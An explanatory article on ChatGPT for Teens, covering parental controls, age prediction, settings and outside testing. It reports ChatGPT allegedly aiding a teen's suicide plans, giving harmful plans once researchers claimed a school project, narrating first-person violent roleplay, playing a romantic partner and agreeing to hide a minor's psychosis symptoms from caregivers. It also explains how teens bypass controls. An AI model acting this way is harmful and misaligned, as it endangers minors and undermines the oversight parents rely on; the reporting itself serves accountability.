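# Parental controls, quiet hours and safety alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

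## What ChatGPT for Teens is and where its parental controls came from

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, safeguards and interface features that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT accounts it identifies as belonging to someone aged 13 to 17. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026. It is not a separate app or model. A teenager signs in to OpenAI's ordinary ChatGPT chatbot, on a free or paid personal plan, and automatically gets tighter limits on some subjects, extra reminders and more prominent study tools. Parents who want to manage settings, or have OpenAI warn them when something seems badly wrong, have to connect their own ChatGPT account to the teenager's.

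OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, as it stood on 3 December 2026, lists three kinds of information that can place an account in the teen experience: the age on the account, an age the user has verified, and age prediction. Age prediction is OpenAI's automated estimate, based on account and usage signals, of whether a user is under 18. Adults mistakenly identified as under 18 can prove their age and leave the teen experience. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that the worldwide roll-out began on 18 August, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September.

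Nearly a third of American teenagers use AI chatbots every day, and ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

On teen accounts, ChatGPT automatically tries to reduce graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from November 2026, adds that these accounts carry no advertising. Under OpenAI's written rules for its models, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Teens also get reminders to take a break, and to check a picture for private details before uploading it.

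For schoolwork, study mode guides students with hints and questions instead of giving the solution. When a teen seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, a homework reminder suggests switching to study mode.

### What a linked parent adds

A parent or guardian and a teen can link their ChatGPT accounts when one accepts an invitation from the other. Linking opens the parental controls, a settings page where the parent manages parts of the teen's ChatGPT. Two of the controls are schedules: quiet hours, when the teen's account cannot use ChatGPT, and study hours, when ChatGPT stays available but new chats start in study mode.

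Linking also makes it possible to send the parent safety alerts, which OpenAI calls "safety notifications", about serious concerns. If the concern is self-harm or disordered eating, a trained human reviewer at OpenAI examines the flagged material before any alert goes out.

The comparison below draws on OpenAI's main help page on the subject, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* (version of 1 December 2026), and the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

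| | Teen with no linked parent | Teen with a linked parent |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content | On; the teen cannot turn it off | On; the parent may be able to turn it off |
| Under-18 rules for answers, break and homework reminders | Yes | Yes |
| Study mode and study hours | The teen can set them | The parent can set them |
| Quiet hours | The teen can set them | The parent can set them |
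| Voice, image generation, memory and some other features | No parental switch | The parent can switch them off; the teen cannot reverse it |
| Safety alerts to a parent | None | In a few high-risk situations |
| Parent's access to chats | None | None |

OpenAI's descriptions of the first row are slightly inconsistent. On its parental controls page, it still says that linking accounts "adds" safeguards against graphic content, viral challenges, certain kinds of roleplay and extreme beauty ideals. On its age prediction page, it describes nearly the same list as part of ChatGPT for Teens, whether or not a parent has linked an account. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested both linked and unlinked accounts and reports that the setting is on by default for teen accounts, so the wording about linking appears to be left over from 2025, when it was accurate.

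The alerts are the largest difference between the two columns. If a teen with no linked parent writes about suicide, ChatGPT may respond with care and name a crisis line, but OpenAI has no parent's account to notify. Either the parent or the teen can end the link at any time, which also ends the alerts.

### The Raine lawsuit and the first controls

OpenAI introduced the parental controls almost a year before ChatGPT for Teens and a month after a lawsuit. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Adam had started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork the year before. His parents allege that over months and thousands of exchanges it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and gave him detailed instructions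 in his final hours, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's press release on the case, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

Raine and Raine (2025), in *Complaint*, brought seven claims. Two allege that the product's design was defective and two that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, with one of each pair brought under strict liability and the other under negligence. The remaining three are wrongful death, a survival action (a claim on behalf of the dead person's estate) and a breach of California's unfair competition law. OpenAI has disputed the allegations in this and similar suits.

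Maria Raine told NBC News that ChatGPT "doesn't do anything" even though it knew her son was suicidal and had a plan. *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) repeats her complaint, which bears directly on what OpenAI built next. At the time, ChatGPT had no way to notify a parent about such a conversation.

On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within the next month and described the work as already under way. That may well be true, but the timing makes it hard to treat the lawsuit as incidental. *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit* (Yu, 2025), published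 by ABC News on the day of the announcement, also linked the controls to the lawsuit.

Pressure also came from others besides the Raines. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, had posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, extreme diets and self-injury. ChatGPT usually warned them against these, but when they said the material was for a school project, it produced detailed, personalised plans. According to Knutsson in *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was looking into how AI companies handle children's safety.

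Robbie Torney, who leads AI programmes at Common Sense Media, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September 2025. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) stated that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots and that only 37% of their parents knew. The second figure matters for any tool that a parent has to set up.

OpenAI released the controls on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system that a parent in late 2026 would recognise. A parent or a teen sends an invitation, the other accepts, and the parent can then:

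- set quiet hours;
- turn off voice mode, memory or image generation;
- keep the teen's conversations out of model training.

The parental controls included self-harm alerts from the start. Automated systems flagged a possible danger and a small team of trained people reviewed it. If they saw signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent had opted out. OpenAI conceded that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that sending them was better than staying silent. Torney, quoted in the announcement, called the controls "a good starting point" and only one piece of what keeps teens safe online.

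The content safeguards worked differently then. They switched on when a parent and a teen linked accounts, and the parent could switch them off. OpenAI regarded this as a stopgap. Its *Building towards age prediction* had already set out a plan to recognise under-18s and automatically restrict their experience, and described parental controls as the most reliable tool for families "in the meantime".

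### From age prediction to the August 2026 launch

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans. Accounts that the system judged likely to belong to someone under 18 now received the content safeguards automatically. Teens who gave their real age at sign-up were already getting them, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). From then on, parental controls added to the teen protections but were no longer needed to turn them on.

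OpenAI faced more lawsuits in the first half of 2026, and the allegations came to include violence as well as suicide. Families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, and in June Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over risks to minors.

On 13 July OpenAI extended the alerts to tell parents if it banned their linked teen's account for violent activity. The date comes from a note OpenAI added to its 2025 announcement, which survives in the Swedish edition, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). OpenAI intended the alerts to be narrow and excluded fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, and general anger. The same update gave parents a switch that makes every new chat start in study mode. Three days later, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) presented both changes alongside more frequent break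 reminders, and compared keeping teenagers away from AI with keeping an earlier generation off the internet.

OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, from 1 August 2026, lists nine settings that parents had just before the launch, including quiet hours with a single daily window, and alerts for self-harm concerns and violence-related bans. Linking, quiet hours and self-harm alerts therefore predate ChatGPT for Teens. CNN's launch story, carried by NBC Palm Springs, listed quiet hours among the new features, though parents had been able to set them for almost eleven months.

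For parents, the launch itself brought two additions. One was study hours. The other was a promise of alerts about disordered eating. Most of what was new in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) was aimed at the teenagers themselves:

- an introduction to the learning and safety features at first use;
- homework reminders;
- a caution before they upload sensitive images;
- stricter rules against ChatGPT presenting itself as a being with feelings.

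OpenAI also began publishing results from testing its models against standards for under-18 users. It grouped these with a year of earlier work under the name "ChatGPT for Teens".

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argued that teenagers without a safe version would go to a less safe one. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) contrasted her argument with an earlier statement by Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, that social AI companions are built to create attachment and are not safe for children. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media called the promise of disordered-eating alerts one of "the right commitments", but pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how long alerts took to arrive or how often the system missed a case.

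The disordered-eating alerts were not available on launch day. OpenAI said they would follow in the coming weeks, and the Youth AI Safety Institute says they arrived on 10 September. For about three weeks, a parent who had skimmed the announcement could have believed the alerts were already active. The institute criticised OpenAI for not telling parents when each promised feature went live.

### Changes between September and December 2026

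The technology news site Engadget published the fullest independent description of the tools, *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*, on 6 September 2026. The guide covers the linking procedure and each setting with its default, recommends which settings to change, and includes Jonas's account of how OpenAI handles alerts. It predates the disordered-eating alerts by four days.

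OpenAI's help pages are more current and are the best evidence of how the company intends each control to work, though not of how well it works. The company revises them often and marks them only with relative dates such as "Updated: 2 days ago", so readers can usually date a change only to the period between two saved versions.

The list of settings grew from nine on 1 August to ten in Engadget's guide, with the addition of study hours, and to eleven by the 22 November version of *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The eleventh is a switch for Health, a ChatGPT feature that can connect to a teen's health data. By that date parents could also schedule several blocks of quiet hours instead of one.

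On 1 August, OpenAI said that the setting to use a linked teen's conversations for model training was off by default. Engadget in September, and OpenAI in November and December, said it was on by default. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the default or corrected its description, but parents who care about it can check the setting.

OpenAI's newest alerts may notify a linked parent when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends the teen's account over a serious concern about harm to others. Previously, OpenAI alerted parents about violence only after it had closed the teen's account. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI was still introducing the new alerts gradually and warned parents that their teen's account might not have them yet.

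## Linking a parent's account to a teen's

The parent and the teen each need a ChatGPT account, because one has to send an invitation and the other has to accept it. *ChatGPT parental controls*, a guide from the British online-safety nonprofit Internet Matters (as of 23 August 2026), starts with the same requirement. A parent who has never used ChatGPT has to sign up first, and so does a teen who only uses it without logging in.

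### Sending and accepting an invitation

Engadget's guide of 6 September 2026 breaks the parent's side into seven steps:

1. From the profile page, open "Settings".
2. Choose "Parental controls". In the mobile app, this is under "App settings".
3. Choose "Add family member".
4. Under "Invite by", pick email or phone.
5. Type in the teen's email address or phone number.
6. Under "This person is", pick "My child".
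7. Send the invitation.

OpenAI's help page, as of 1 December 2026, gives the same steps with small differences. The parent chooses between phone and email under "Invite family member", and there is no separate step for saying who the person is. OpenAI wrote these instructions for the website, so a parent using the app may see slightly different wording. Entering the right email address matters more than the wording. Internet Matters tells parents to use the one connected to the child's ChatGPT account, which may not be the one the family normally uses.

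The teen then receives a text or email with a link, and sometimes a notification in ChatGPT. A teen who has lost the message can go to "Parental controls" in their settings and select "Accept invite". Nothing changes on the teen's account until they accept. After that, their name appears under "Family members" on the parent's screen, and the parent selects it to open the settings. Safety alerts can take a few more hours to become active.

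Teens can also start the process. According to Engadget, they follow the same steps as a parent but pick "My parent or guardian". By December, OpenAI was describing a separate "Invite a parent" option in the teen's settings. Once the parent accepts, the teen can see which controls are on or off.

The published steps don't require the adult to prove that they are the teen's parent or guardian. Both sides must agree to the link, which protects a teen from being linked to a stranger against their will but may not stop the teen from choosing an older sibling or a friend.

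One parent can link to several teens, but each teen can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. This is awkward for separated parents, or any two adults who share responsibility for a teen, because only one of them can change the settings and receive the alerts. The other has to rely on being told. To hand the role over, the family would have to end the first link and send a new invitation.

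### When an invitation does not work

The failure that OpenAI describes in most detail is an invitation link that opens ChatGPT but offers no way to accept. The teen can fix this by signing in on the web with the personal ChatGPT account that matches the email address or phone number the invitation was sent to, then accepting the pending invitation under "Parental controls". A teen signed in to a different account, such as one with another email address, could easily run into this problem.

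The sender sees a pending invitation labelled "Invitation sent", with options to resend or cancel it. If it went to the wrong address, the sender can cancel it and send another. The sender also has to send a new invitation if the first one expires. OpenAI does not state how long an invitation lasts, so a parent who sent one weeks ago may want to check whether it is still pending.

If a linked account disappears, or the two accounts show conflicting information about the link, OpenAI asks families to contact support and include the exact error message. Parents can change some settings by asking ChatGPT, but they have to manage invitations and links through the settings menu.

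### How either side can end the link

Either the parent or the teen can end the link by selecting "Unlink accounts", and the teen does not need permission. If the teen unlinks, OpenAI notifies the parent, but only after the controls have been removed. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, described the same notification when it covered the first version of the controls in 2025.

Unlinking the accounts stops the alerts and gives the teen back control of the settings the parent had locked, but the teen protections stay on. For example, if the parent had turned off the Health feature, a teen who is otherwise eligible can use it again after reconnecting it and its data sources.

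A teenager can remove the parental controls by unlinking the accounts, which raises doubts about how much control they give a parent. The notification the parent receives partly addresses this by giving them a reason to start a conversation. But the arrangement only works if the teen is willing to stay linked or would rather not explain why they left.

### What happens when OpenAI decides the user is 18

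The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the teen as 18 or older. The 28 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic transition that the company was still introducing gradually. The teen gets about a week's notice and a reminder on or shortly before the day of the transition, and OpenAI also tells the linked parent. The teen protections stay in place until the transition.

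On the day itself, several things stop together:

- the parent loses access to the account's settings;
- quiet hours and study hours set through the link no longer apply;
- safety alerts to the parent end;
- OpenAI turns off the teen protections.

Other account settings stay the same. OpenAI notifies both people that their accounts have been unlinked, and the former family member may appear in the settings as "No longer connected" or "Unlinked".

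The new adult can turn "Reduce sensitive content" back on, but this restores only part of the earlier protection. They can also choose a Trusted Contact, one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. This is a separate feature for users aged 18 or older, or 19 or older in Korea.

The link ends when OpenAI decides that the user is an adult, which may not happen on their 18th birthday. According to OpenAI's page on age prediction, the decision can be based on a verified date of birth or on a finding by ChatGPT that the user is an adult. A mistake could therefore remove the controls from a younger teen's account.

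The week's notice gives a family time to object, but the parent cannot correct the mistake directly. OpenAI tells parents to ask the teen to check the age shown in the account settings and, if the option is available, verify it. Only the teen can complete the verification, and a 16-year-old who is happy to receive an adult account early may have little reason to do so. If the controls have already ended when verification shows that the user is under 18, the parent may also need to link the accounts again.

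### Teens whom the link does not reach

OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission but does not check for it at sign-up, so a 14-year-old can open an account and use it for a year without telling a parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute wrote in its October 2026 assessment that "parental control is not parental consent." When the institute's testers created accounts, ChatGPT asked for their age but not for proof from a document or an outside service.

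A teen who gives their real age but hasn't linked their account to a parent's still gets ChatGPT for Teens, but no alerts go to a parent, and the teen alone decides whether to set quiet hours. Even linked teens can get around a parent's controls without any technical skill. Internet Matters warns that children can avoid the controls by using ChatGPT without logging in. Consumer Reports gave the same warning about the 2025 controls and added that a teen can open a second account with a different email address.

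A second account may be harder for a parent to notice than an unlinked one. OpenAI promises to notify the parent when a teen unlinks, but starting to use another account doesn't unlink the first, which stays under "Family members" on the parent's screen. The second account gets the ordinary teen protections if the teen gives their real age. If the teen claims to be an adult, the account gets those protections only if OpenAI works out that the claim is false.

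### How OpenAI estimates a user's age

Age prediction exists mainly for that last case. It can place an account in ChatGPT for Teens even when the date of birth says that the user is an adult. OpenAI, in the 28 November version of its help page, gives these examples of the signals it may use:

- the general topics the user talks about;
- the times of day they use ChatGPT;
- how and when they use the account;
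- how long the account has existed.

When OpenAI introduced the system in January, it also listed the user's stated age and patterns of use over time as signals. It has not published how much weight it gives each signal.

An age prediction can change as signals accumulate. If a new prediction suggests that the holder of an adult account may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens and keeps it active. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. A teenager can ignore both and keep using the account with the teen protections, but an adult must prove their age to get the full version back.

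OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for these checks. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Some accounts cannot use the service. In late November, a fault in OpenAI's mobile apps was showing the "Verify age" option to people who could not use it.

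After a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This is reasonable for an adult who does not want to be assessed repeatedly, but it means age prediction will not detect a teenager who borrows the verified account of a parent or older sibling.

Families can check how OpenAI classifies an account by opening "Settings", then "Account", then "Age". The entry shows only whether the account is in the under-18 or 18-and-over category, and nobody can edit the date of birth there. OpenAI offers this view on personal accounts that are eligible for age prediction. It is probably the most useful feature in this part of the product for parents, because it shows in less than a minute whether the teen protections should be on, although the teen has to show them the screen.

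If OpenAI's age-detection system requires stronger evidence before treating someone as a teenager, it will tend to restrict fewer adults but miss more teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had placed some adults in the teen experience in early 2026, and that some of them saw the demand for proof of age as an invasion of privacy.

There is less public evidence about teenagers the system mistakes for adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week, the system would misclassify about 12 million of them. The real number could be well below that, because the system does not need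 to identify teens who give their true age. The 12% figure also describes an earlier version of the system. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

### The test with accounts registered as 19

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested what it takes for OpenAI to notice a teenager on an adult account. Its testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and behaved like much younger users. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing rides from their parents.

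OpenAI did not move any of the accounts to ChatGPT for Teens, even after the testers stopped hinting and wrote that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT did not ask them to verify their age, and they saw no sign of extra safeguards or feature limits.

ChatGPT can adjust its tone to a 13-year-old while OpenAI still classifies the account as an adult's. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), writing from inside the institute, quotes a reply that took the user's age into account: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." The institute worries that a parent who sees an answer like this will assume that the teen protections are on, which seems a likely mistake. Only the age category in the settings shows which experience the account is in.

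OpenAI disputed what the test showed. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said it deliberately relies on several signals instead of simply accepting the age a user states, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. It said users get some added content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

It is sensible not to act on one sentence alone, because adults write fiction in the voice of children, ask questions on behalf of their sons and daughters, and make jokes. A system that restricted every account containing the words "I'm 13" would restrict many adults. But the topics and hours of the testers' chats also pointed to a young user, and OpenAI names both as possible signals.

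The timing of the test is a better defence. If a prediction can take 14 days, a test that ends after seven cannot show that the system would have missed these accounts. The accounts were also new, which limited what OpenAI could learn from how long they had existed or from long-term patterns of use. A team of testers starting more than 20 new chats a day across several accounts also may not look much like a teenager, whatever the chats are about.

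The test shows only that a young teenager who registers as an adult can spend at least a week outside ChatGPT for Teens, even after telling ChatGPT their age repeatedly. OpenAI's reply does not contradict this, and judging by the company's own figure, the delay can last twice as long. Fowler argues that seven days is already too long and that OpenAI should either identify teens much faster or check ages more strictly before giving anyone access.

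The claim about interim protections is harder to assess. The institute saw no change in its accounts, but it wouldn't have seen one if OpenAI had applied the weaker protections from the first day. Comparing the answers on a new account with those on a verified adult's account would be a better test. Running the original experiment for three or four weeks would also be inexpensive and would settle most of the argument about timing.

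The institute would prefer to treat every user as under 18 until they verify that they are an adult. This would close the gap almost completely, at least for people who log in. It would also require a great many adults to show their face or identity document to an outside company before using the full version of ChatGPT, and the complaints in early 2026 suggest that many would object.

### An example: a 15-year-old who signed up as 19

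A 15-year-old who signs up with a date of birth that makes her 19 starts in the adult experience, because ChatGPT does not ask for proof of age. According to OpenAI, some of her content protections are weaker while the age prediction system gathers signals. She may also see ads, which users of ChatGPT for Teens do not.

To link accounts, a parent creates a ChatGPT account and sends the teen an invitation. If the teen ignores it, the parent can resend it but cannot set quiet hours, switch off features or receive safety alerts.

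If she accepts, the link may not work. OpenAI describes parental controls as a tool for teens and their parents, and Engadget wrote in September that they were available only while a child was under 18. Yet OpenAI also tells people who have moved from a teen account to an adult one that they can set up parental controls again. That advice may not apply to an account that OpenAI has classified as an adult's from the beginning. Her acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee that her father has working controls or alerts.

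The next step is to look together at the age category, which wrongly shows that she is 18 or older. They cannot correct it, because the menu does not let her edit her date of birth, and OpenAI does not show the "Verify age" option there for accounts it already considers adult. Even if the option appeared, her father could not complete the verification for her.

They could wait for age prediction to identify her as a teen. If it does, OpenAI will email her and move the account into ChatGPT for Teens. Her father can then link to it in the usual way, but he will need her to tell him about the move. OpenAI estimates that a prediction can take two weeks, and the prediction could still be wrong.

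In the meantime, she can turn on "Reduce sensitive content" under "Safety" in her settings, as any adult user can. This gives her one of the teen safeguards, but not the others, and she can turn it off whenever she likes.

Opening a new account with her real date of birth is more dependable. OpenAI will place it in ChatGPT for Teens automatically, her father can send an ordinary invitation, and once she accepts he can use all the parental controls. The controls will apply only to the new account, so if she keeps the old one, she can still sign in to it as a 19-year-old, at least until age prediction identifies her as under 18.

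## The settings a parent can change

Once a teen has accepted the link, the parent can select the teen's name under "Parental controls" and change the settings listed there. OpenAI listed eleven settings on 1 December 2026, and the table covers all of them except quiet hours.

ChatGPT Work is OpenAI's productivity agent, which can run code and visit websites to carry out a task. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT, and projects are folders that keep related chats and files together.

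| Setting | What it does when on | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds safeguards against sensitive or age-inappropriate content | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Lets OpenAI use the teen's conversations to improve its models | On |
| Reference saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use saved details to personalise its answers | On where available; may be off in some regions |
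| Health | Lets the teen use the Health feature and connect sources of health data | On where available |
| Codex network access | Lets code that ChatGPT Work runs connect to websites and other online services | On |
| Cloud browser | Lets ChatGPT Work visit public websites in its built-in browser | On |
| Voice Mode | Lets the teen use Voice Mode to talk to ChatGPT | On |
| Image generation | Lets the teen create and edit images, including in ChatGPT Work | On |
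| Study mode | Starts new chats in study mode, except in GPTs and projects | Off |
| Study hours | Starts eligible new chats in study mode at scheduled times | Off, with no hours scheduled |

A parent who links the accounts and keeps these defaults will get safety alerts but won't add any restrictions. The sensitive-content safeguard was already on, the optional features stay available, and both study settings are off.

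### Changing a setting

Parents can change most settings from the list or by asking ChatGPT. For example, if a parent asks ChatGPT to turn off image generation for their teen, it shows the change and the parent selects "Allow" or "Deny". Parents with more than one linked teen should check that the request names the right teen. Parents can set study hours and quiet hours only from the menu. Teens can ask ChatGPT which controls apply to them, but they can't use a chat to change the settings their parent manages.

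Most settings hide or block a feature when turned off. The change may not be immediate, and OpenAI warns that some changes apply only to new conversations, so a teen who keeps returning to the same chat could continue under the old settings. Starting a new chat is the simplest way to check whether a change has worked.

Several switches also cover less than a parent might expect from their names. Turning off both "Codex network access" and "Cloud browser" limits what ChatGPT Work can do online but does not take the teen's ChatGPT offline. Neither switch controls search, plugins or connected apps, and the list of parental controls has no separate switch for them.

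Turning off Health removes it from the teen's sidebar, disconnects its data sources and deletes the synced health data. Existing chats remain, and the teen can still ask ChatGPT ordinary questions about health. If the parent turns Health back on, the teen has to reconnect each data source. Some sources may not accept teenagers or may require a parent's permission.

### What the sensitive-content safeguard covers

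The account remains a teen account if a parent turns this safeguard off. Other teen protections and feature limits may still apply, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, a help page from the start of November 2026. A parent might turn it off for a 17-year-old who keeps getting cautious answers about war while doing history coursework.

The safeguard does not block everything it covers. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested it at its default setting, ChatGPT refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual roleplay but was less consistent with violence. When a tester asked it to play out a shooting at a carnival, ChatGPT said it would keep the scene non-graphic and then narrated it in the first person. OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit first-person violent roleplay even when it is not graphic.

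ChatGPT also missed romantic roleplay that did not use obviously romantic language. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the user's partner. The institute kept the safeguard on, so its results do not show how much worse the answers would be without it. But the safeguard did fail while it was on, so parents cannot assume it will always work, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it will.

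### Whether OpenAI trains on a teen's chats

"Improve the model for everyone" is on by default. OpenAI listed the default as off at the start of August but as on by 5 September, so its wording changed during the five weeks around the launch of ChatGPT for Teens.

The later sources agree that teens' chats train OpenAI's models unless a parent or the teen opts out. The Youth AI Safety Institute reached the same conclusion after its affiliate, Common Sense Privacy, reviewed OpenAI's policies. It is less clear what happened to accounts that families linked before September, so those parents should check the setting rather than rely on what they read at the time.

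The setting covers more than the text of chats. When it is on, OpenAI may also use saved memories to improve its models, according to *Your Year with ChatGPT*, its help page about a yearly summary feature. The institute reports that OpenAI may review voice clips that users share and train on them, though a separate setting can exclude audio.

It makes sense to decide early whether to allow training on the teen's conversations. A deletion request keeps data out of future training, but the institute points out that it does not remove what OpenAI has already used. Turning the setting off should not affect the teen's everyday use, since it controls what OpenAI may do with the conversations and not which features are available.

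This switch does not cover all use of a teen's data. When the institute created teen accounts, it found settings for personalised marketing, marketing measurement and personalised ads on by default, and the parental controls include none of these settings. It says a new California law will require OpenAI to turn them off for teens there. Its testers saw no advertisements on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but ChatGPT often recommended products with photos, prices and links to buy them.

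### The case for turning memory off

Memory lets ChatGPT use information from one chat in another. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds of memory. Saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. The "Reference chat history" setting lets ChatGPT use information from past chats even if the user never asked it to remember anything.

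The parental control has the same name as the first setting. Engadget says it also covers past conversations, but OpenAI says only, on a separate help page, that linked parents can manage "supported memory controls". So the parental control may leave some personalisation on. To check, the parent and teen can open "Settings", then "Personalization", then "Memory" on the teen's account and see whether an option for chat history is still on.

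Engadget most strongly recommends that parents consider turning off saved memories. Its reporter relies mainly on Josh Golin, the director of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for a safer internet for children. Golin called memory one of "the most attachment-driving design features" of ChatGPT. He argues that a chatbot is less likely to form a relationship with a user if it remembers less about them.

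Engadget also cites a Drexel University study as apparent support. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts came from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The researchers found them by searching for words related to addiction, attachment and dependence.

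In 60 of the posts, teens were frustrated by their own use, and in 43 they described feeling attached to a character. Others wrote about lost sleep, falling grades and neglected friends. But the study did not measure the effect of memory. Namvarpour and colleagues mention it near the end of their discussion, as one of several qualities that make overreliance on companion chatbots hard to separate from "authentic-feeling relationships".

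In the same discussion, Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in memory's favour, in which users liked it and felt more valued when a chatbot remembered a health complaint and asked about it later. That may be pleasant or even useful, but it is also close to what worries Golin.

A newer Drexel study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), deals with memory more directly. It drew on 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model had classified as likely to be written by teenagers. Some of the posts were about ChatGPT. The researchers argue that when a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, users can feel they share a history with it, which can deepen an emotional bond.

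The researchers also describe users who wrote about repeatedly reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and some who reacted to a changed model as if they had lost someone. They want users to control what a chatbot remembers and to have clear ways to delete it or start again, but they do not recommend removing memory altogether. A parental switch that the teen cannot reverse gives that control to the parent.

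Golin's argument is plausible, but neither study tests it, because neither compared teens with memory on to teens with it off. Both studies selected posts that already suggested attachment or overuse. Character.AI's invented characters are also quite different from a chatbot that a teen mostly uses for help with algebra.

Memory also poses a privacy risk, because it can store things a teen later regrets sharing. One of the institute's testers described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget them. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also suggested speaking to an adult. The institute considers this a safety failure because, under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not help a minor hide symptoms from a caregiver.

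A teen who turns memory off loses mostly convenience. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a help page from 18 November 2026, memory can help study mode account for a student's learning goals, the topics they have covered and the kind of explanation they prefer. Study mode works without memory, but the student may have to repeat this information in each new chat.

For most families, that is a small sacrifice for reducing a risk that researchers have not yet measured. The decision is harder when a teen already confides in ChatGPT. Golin worries about such teens, but the newer Drexel study suggests that they might also be upset if ChatGPT suddenly stopped remembering them. It would be better to tell them before changing the setting.

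### Engadget's advice on the other features

Engadget's other recommendations are one reporter's opinions, based on experience covering OpenAI. The reporter would turn off model training and leave image generation and Voice Mode on. Image generation can produce useful infographics as well as silly pictures, and voice can make ChatGPT more accessible.

The reporter would ignore the two ChatGPT Work settings for now, because few teens are likely to use that tool. That may be right, but ignoring the settings leaves both on. A teen who does not use ChatGPT Work loses nothing if a parent turns them off, and the parent then does not have to notice if the teen starts using it. The guide has no advice about Health, which was added to the list later.

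Parents have little independent evidence to help them decide about the voice and image settings. The Youth AI Safety Institute did not test either feature, so its findings about written chats may not apply to voice or images.

### How study mode and study hours work

Study mode changes how ChatGPT responds to a student but uses the same model. OpenAI launched it in July 2025 with instructions the company wrote with help from teachers, scientists and education researchers, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). ChatGPT might ask what the student already knows, offer a hint about the next step, or explain an idea simply before adding detail. It can then ask a question to check whether the student has understood.

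Students can upload a worksheet, class notes or a photo of a problem. On the web, they turn study mode on by typing "@study" in the message box and selecting "Study" from the suggestions. In the mobile apps, they find it under the plus sign. Study mode is not available in GPTs, projects or temporary chats. OpenAI warns that it makes mistakes and sometimes gives a direct answer. When that happens, the student can ask for hints.

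OpenAI originally built study mode with college students in mind, and students could turn it off at any time. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reported at the time that OpenAI offered no parental controls to lock students into it.

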